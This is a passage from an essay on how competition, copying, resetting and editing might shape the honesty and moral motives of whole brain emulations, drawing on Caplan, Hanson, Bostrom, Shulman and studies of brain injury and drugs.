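Caplan thinks employers would instead want docile workers. In his review for Econlib, he asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. A later Econlib post (2016) describes how an owner could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives to see what they can do, then threaten every other copy with pain if it does less. Caplan compares copying docile workers to breeding farm animals. He doesn't expect sympathy to restrain the owners. In another Econlib exchange (2016), he predicts that people would treat ems much as they treat video game characters.

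In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson agrees with Caplan that the test is productivity per subjective minute, but argues that docile workers would fail it. He says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that in none of the dozens of articles he read on what makes workers productive did robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan's counterexample, which Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status*, is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and still built a bomb. Hanson has the better evidence, but it comes from employers who could not restore a worker from a saved copy after an experiment on her went wrong. He also points out in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have varied widely in how much they submit at work. Employers could therefore find fairly submissive people without having to create any.

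Docility would make an em's moral conduct depend on her owner's orders, a point neither economist dwells on. A docile em robs humans if her owner tells her to and refrains if he forbids it. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 men kept giving a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Ems copied from those 26 might be polite, punctual and law-abiding for years, but they would still do harm if their owners ordered it.

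Even if Hanson is right, there would be a similar gap. Selection by employers would reward honesty towards whoever pays for the copies, but it would reward honesty towards other people only as far as they can punish dishonesty. An employer loses money when its bookkeeper steals from it, so it will copy bookkeepers who don't. But it may gain money when a bookkeeper misleads its customers, so it will copy a scrupulous one only if those customers can tell the difference and go elsewhere.

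### Love, humour and play

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how selection might change much more than honesty. Bostrom starts by observing that people today don't behave in the ways that would leave the most descendants. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly anyone does. Selection hasn't removed this behavior because humans reproduce slowly. Uploads could double their numbers in days, so any preference that led them to make fewer copies would soon become rare.

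In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads begin to buy in mental skills that they used to supply themselves. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves can still do so, but they lose out to competitors who don't. The result may be a brilliant, productive economy made of modules, with no conscious beings in it. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose whatever doesn't help them compete. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting among the things people enjoy for their own sake. People enjoy them because doing so was useful to their ancestors, but the fittest upload might want only to do repetitive work.

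Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution tends to improve things. He also considers a reason for hope, that play and display can be useful as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and a lavish party shows that the host is rich. But uploads don't need to attract mates in order to reproduce, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind or bank account would give better information than a party, for less money. If some human generosity is also a display, such inspections would remove the reason for it too.

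The effect on pro-social norms would be uneven. Love and friendship support what the promise-keeping model calls care for the other, but employers don't need that care if contracts are enough. Keeping one's word is useful in any economy that trades, whether or not the traders like each other, so Bostrom's grim worker could still be perfectly honest. The scenario is also less certain than it sounds, because the tastes on his list may help people work. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book on the subject, raises the question of whether happiness makes a worker more productive. If friendship keeps an em sane and inventive over a subjective century, employers will keep copying ems who have friends.

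### Copies that give up their lives for one another

Carl Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition among whole brain emulations (ems) would favour those that are unusually self-sacrificing, though only towards their own kind. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if each member is ready to die for the group's shared aims, as a worker bee dies for the hive.

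Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people do their best work for only part of the day, and none while they sleep. An em's operator could save her state at her freshest moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, delete it afterwards and give the hardware to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for any job that takes less than about an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that an em produces 30 units an hour at her best and 10 on average over a life that includes boredom and sleep. A lineage that works only at its best can pay almost 30 for an hour of computing. It bids the price up, and an em who earns 10 an hour because she insists on living continuously can no longer afford to run. In Hanson's subsistence economy, even an advantage of 11 to 10 would eventually have the same result.

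Self-concerned ems can't easily adopt this method, because each copy would try to escape deletion. Members of a superorganism wouldn't try to escape, so they could also let their operator train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one and delete the rest. A lineage that funded such experiments could protect the result without patents, since no member would sell unauthorised copies of herself.

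Shulman thinks that some people's beliefs would already allow them to agree to such a life. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as losing a day's memories. Others might think of it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish founder has reason to make her copies unselfish. If she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she gets more of what she wants if each cares about the other as much as about itself.

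Shulman then explains how a lineage would keep its members loyal. Before using a saved state widely, the lineage would run copies of it through psychological tests and staged temptations, and would examine the software directly. If the lineage stages 999 temptations for every real one, a copy who can't tell them apart should put the chance that any given one is real at one in a thousand. Her values could still change after testing, but they have little time to do so because she works only briefly before another copy of the same tested state replaces her.

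In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that if an upload starts to feel differently after a while, one can "reboot from disk". She adds that Big Brother could do the same. Resetting preserves whatever was in the file, whether kindness or fanaticism. It also prevents an upload from learning from the people she has wronged, because she never remembers them.

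### Altruism that stops at the edge of the lineage

A formula from biology shows why so much self-sacrifice inside a lineage wouldn't have to reach anyone outside it. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an inherited tendency to help others at one's own expense. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c.

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring for humans and in future copies for ems. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to have the same inherited tendency. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Two fresh copies of one em inherit everything from the same file, so their r is 1. The table shows how large the benefit must be if the helper's side loses 10 future copies or, among humans, 10 offspring.

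| Helper and recipient | r | Benefit at which selection favours helping |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh copies of one em | 1 | More than 10 |
| Two human siblings | 1/2 | More than 20 |
| Two human first cousins | 1/8 | More than 80 |
| Ems from unrelated lineages | 0 | No benefit is large enough |

Selection favours a sacrifice that an em (a brain emulation) makes for its own copies whenever the lineage gains more than it loses. It does not favour sacrifices for unrelated ems, however much good they would do, or for an em's human sister, since helping her raise three children adds no copies to the lineage.

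The rule describes which tendencies spread, so a newly scanned woman would still love her sister. But suppose one lineage gives so much to outsiders that it grows 1 per cent less per round than an equally able lineage that gives nothing. If they start at the same size, the generous lineage will be half as large as the other after 69 rounds.

The zero in the last row also has exceptions. Trade with strangers can leave the helper better off, in which case it isn't a sacrifice and the rule allows it. Relatedness between lineages can also rise above zero if generous ems can recognise each other and help only each other, though recognition has to be fairly reliable, as in Gauthier's condition. Shulman's argument is therefore compatible with decent treatment of outsiders, but it gives no reason to expect it when they have nothing to offer.

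Shulman gives the example of a society that strikes first and destroys its rival, but loses 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. People who value their own lives would consider that a catastrophe. A superorganism would consider it a success, because its members are willing to die for each other and it would replace the dead as soon as it had built new hardware. It would therefore be more willing to start a war that wiped out other societies.

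### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that sharing values takes a lot of resources and that Shulman overestimates how much it achieves. He says successful systems in nature and business enforce loyalty much more on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees share more than a nation's citizens. He adds that even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

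He objects to constant resetting because it discards what workers learn. Suppose one copy becomes good at tax law and another at negotiating leases. Nobody knows how to merge the two minds, so a lineage that allows only one master version has to choose between them or accept one that is mediocre at both. He also doubts that testing for loyalty has no drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

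Finally, he thinks ordinary property and contracts would provide most of the gains. A copy could agree before she existed that she would start with certain resources and end when she could no longer pay for hardware. Her lineage would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying them within the lineage too would add little expense. He concedes that ems copied from one highly trained worker would find it easier to share values. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that shared values aren't enough, since copies who all believed that the individual comes first would still refuse to die for each other.

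Hanson's reply gives good reasons to expect thousands of moderately loyal lineages rather than one that absorbs the world. It does less to remove the moral worry, because a lineage doesn't have to be enormous to treat members and outsiders very differently, as human families and clans often have. But his alternative is better for outsiders in one way, because lineages that live by contract have to deal honestly with people who don't share their values, whereas a superorganism that makes everything it needs could lose the ability to do so.

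### Choosing the first ems and restraining competition

As a remedy, Shulman suggests shaping the character of the earliest ems through careful choice, testing and cultivation, so that any superorganisms descend from benevolent people. Hanson thinks that if scanning were expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. In that case, a committee that picked those few dozen would have more influence over the morals of the em world than any parent, priest or legislator has had over humans.

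Choosing carefully whom to copy would be a poor safeguard by itself, because companies would be looking for productive people at the same time and might copy them first. Bostrom adds that even a well-chosen population would change. Error-correcting codes can make copying exact, but people still grow, learn and combine new skills, and any of this could produce an emulated mind that cares only about multiplying. Preventing this altogether would require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself, which he thinks nobody should want.

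He prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax ems who outsource their minds and subsidise those who keep human interests. In the earlier calculation, a levy that cut the copying of compliant ems by about 2 per cent a round would cancel their advantage. Competition between governments makes this difficult. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's output and one gives up 2 per cent of growth per round to protect kindness. After 232 rounds it will have 1 per cent of world output. Its rulers might foresee this and drop the policy long before they had to.

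Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could keep such a policy going, because it would have no rivals to outgrow it. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance, and Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should try to create one. Shulman thinks superorganisms could help create one. Two lineages that distrusted each other could staff a joint team of inspectors, with each lineage's members watching the other's. Because the team could send only short public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets it had learned, neither side would have to fear that inspection was a cover for spying.

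Shulman says that these methods could enforce either a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", with one loyal police officer for every resident and no chance of an officer having second thoughts. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make oppression global. Human tyrannies have sometimes ended because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A digital soldier recently reset to a tested saved state would be much less likely to refuse, so decent rule by a singleton would have to come from its founders and its constitution.

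### Why an honest person would refuse to be made dishonest

Selection changes who is in a population, whereas editing can change the people themselves. A digital person has a defence against editing because she judges a proposed change by her current values. Suppose an employer offers an honest em double pay if she will let it remove her discomfort at lying. She can foresee that she would then deceive clients and not mind, which gives her a reason to refuse, because she doesn't want them deceived. Yudkowsky has used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want anyone killed.

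The defence protects whatever values an em has, so a cruel em has the same reason to refuse to be made kinder. It also protects some kinds of honesty less well than others. An em who follows the rule "I must not lie" could argue that signing a consent form for the edit isn't a lie. Most people would call this cheating, much as they blame a driver for what he does after choosing to get drunk, but the rule by itself doesn't forbid it. Some people also dislike their own scruples, and an em who loses sleep over trivial untruths might ask for relief and be changed more than she needed.

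An em who firmly refuses to give up her honesty all at once could still give it up in small steps. Suppose she has ten units of honesty and cares about it so much that she wants £10 for each unit, or £100 for all ten at once. After selling one unit she cares a little less and wants only £9 for the next, then £8, and so on. Ten separate sales bring in 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = £55, so an employer with £60 could buy all her honesty one unit at a time. The writer Scott Alexander made the same point about Gandhi in 2012. An em who foresees this has reason to refuse the first sale, or to commit herself to stopping after the second. Her later self may not see the point of the limit, so somebody else has to enforce it.

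Bostrom suggests that before changing herself, an upload could make a copy and give it the authority to reverse the change within a certain time if it disapproved. The copy would have her old values and no new ones to defend. But the arrangement works only if the copy stays independent and keeps its power to reverse the change. If her employer owns the hardware they both run on, it could edit the copy as well, or wait until the time ran out.

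Poverty would make refusal much harder. An em on a subsistence wage whose competitors have accepted the edit may have to choose between becoming dishonest and being switched off.

An employer could also avoid the argument by editing a copy. The original keeps her conscience and her job, and may be paid a fee, while the copy wakes up without scruples and feels no loss. The original still has a reason to refuse if she cares about clients in general, but much less of one if she cares about not doing wrong herself. The employer also doesn't need her agreement in particular. If it asks a thousand lineages and 990 refuse, it can fill every vacancy with copies from the other ten. Nearly everyone could therefore be persuaded to refuse, with almost no effect on what most working ems are like.

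Learning to edit brains would also select for a degree of callousness. Nobody designed these minds, so they have no labeled part that controls honesty. Early editors would have to work by trial and error, and most random changes to a brain do harm. The ems who volunteered would be those willing to create damaged versions of themselves and then delete them.

An attacker who seized the machine an upload ran on would not need her consent. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that gathers predictions about how uploads' values might change, report a concern that such an attacker could immediately replace her with a mind loyal to the attacker. If the attacker had stolen enough of her personal information, the replacement could pass for her. Her friends might conclude that her values had changed, without realizing that she had been replaced.

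The survey also covers minds that merge. Ems might link several brains together, as a human brain links its two halves, and those willing to do so could gain a large advantage. A norm about how two people should treat each other would no longer apply once they had become one. Sotala and Yampolskiy don't assume that all such changes are bad, since earlier generations would have disliked some of the values people have today.

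### What injuries and drugs do to moral responses

Injuries and drugs give some idea of how changeable a human conscience is, although nobody has edited one. The clearest evidence comes from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps bring emotion into decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with this damage on both sides of the brain. One dilemma asked whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find and kill everybody in hiding. The patients approved of such acts more often than healthy people or people with other brain injuries did, but answered easier questions normally.

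The injury apparently weakens guilt but leaves spite, or something close to it, intact, so it doesn't simply reduce emotion. In a separate study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than healthy people did, which looks like increased anger. Ian Krajbich and colleagues later had such patients play several games for money and concluded that they gave unusually little weight to guilt.

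The age at injury matters too. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied and stole, and neither could reason well about moral problems. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly but can still explain the rules they break. An em whose editor weakened her guilt would probably resemble those injured as adults. She could pass a written ethics test, so anyone checking for tampering would have to watch what she did.

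All these groups were tiny because such injuries are rare, and an accident doesn't damage exactly one region. Drug experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can assign the drug at random. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject unfair offers. In a later study, the same drug raised the amount people would pay to spare a stranger a mild electric shock from about 44p to about 73p. It also raised the amount they would pay to spare themselves, so it may have made harm in general seem worse rather than making people more altruistic.

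The effect on responses to unfair offers is a reason to worry about editing people to make them better. Rejecting such an offer punishes greed at the rejecter's own expense, and many norms survive because some people are willing to do that. An edit that made ems gentler could leave them less able to defend the norms that protect them.

Research on the hormone oxytocin shows that an exciting first result can fail to replicate. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that an oxytocin nasal spray increased trust. In a game where players could entrust money to a stranger, 13 of 29 who inhaled oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 who inhaled a placebo. Newspapers called oxytocin the moral molecule. A 2015 review of later attempts found no reliable effect, and in 2020 Carolyn Declerck, Ernst Fehr (who had worked on the original study) and colleagues published a preregistered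 replication with 677 people that found no overall effect on trust.

Larger attempts to change human values have a poor record too. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most people who join cults eventually leave, that dictatorships have met wide resistance when they tried to remake their citizens, and that therapy for psychopaths may only teach them to manipulate people better, though they also cite a more hopeful view. They add that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify.

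That would give ems some protection at first, but perhaps not for long. The oxytocin researchers had to compare different people, whose ordinary differences could hide a real effect or look like one. Someone who edited half of a thousand identical copies and compared them with the rest would avoid this problem. Apart from the ethical difficulties, few of those that have slowed this research in humans would remain. But researchers could still find an edit that changes one response without knowing what else it changes, and Salamon warns that once someone starts editing, brains "can become inhuman fast".

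### Using the same tools to keep people good

Every method described so far can also preserve or strengthen pro-social motives. Resetting an em would restore her original conscience as reliably as her loyalty to an employer. It would undo any slow decline in her norms over a long career, as well as any damage from a bad year. A lock on further edits would let a decent person stay decent, even if she later became poor and tempted.

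Editors could also try to make people morally better. Some philosophers, notably Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argue that humans need moral enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or other technology to improve their motives, because technology has made human malice and carelessness much more dangerous. The philosopher John Harris objected that someone who can no longer choose to do wrong has lost a freedom worth having. His objection is stronger against an edit that makes wrongdoing impossible than against one that only increases sympathy, since sympathetic people still decide what to do. Consent would be the harder problem for ems, because an operator could enhance a copy before it was awake and could be asked.

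There might be a market for some pro-social motives. Oesterheld mentions that if editors could adjust single traits, they could make ems especially thoughtful and friendly. Frank's argument implies that a lineage would attract clients if it could prove that it had locked its honesty in place. But demand would determine which virtues were strengthened or locked in. Clients pay for honesty towards themselves, while hardly anyone would pay for an em to care about biological humans who had lost their savings, or about unregistered copies that couldn't complain. Ems will keep that sort of concern under competition only if their founders insist on it or a government makes it a condition of copying.

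Preventing motives from changing also preserves any mistakes in them. Suppose a scanning programme had existed in Britain in 1750 and had chosen kind, honest, well-tested people. Many of them would have thought the slave trade unpleasant but normal. If their scanned minds had been reset to keep their values from drifting, they would still have thought so in 1792, when around 400,000 people who had been free to change their minds petitioned against the trade.
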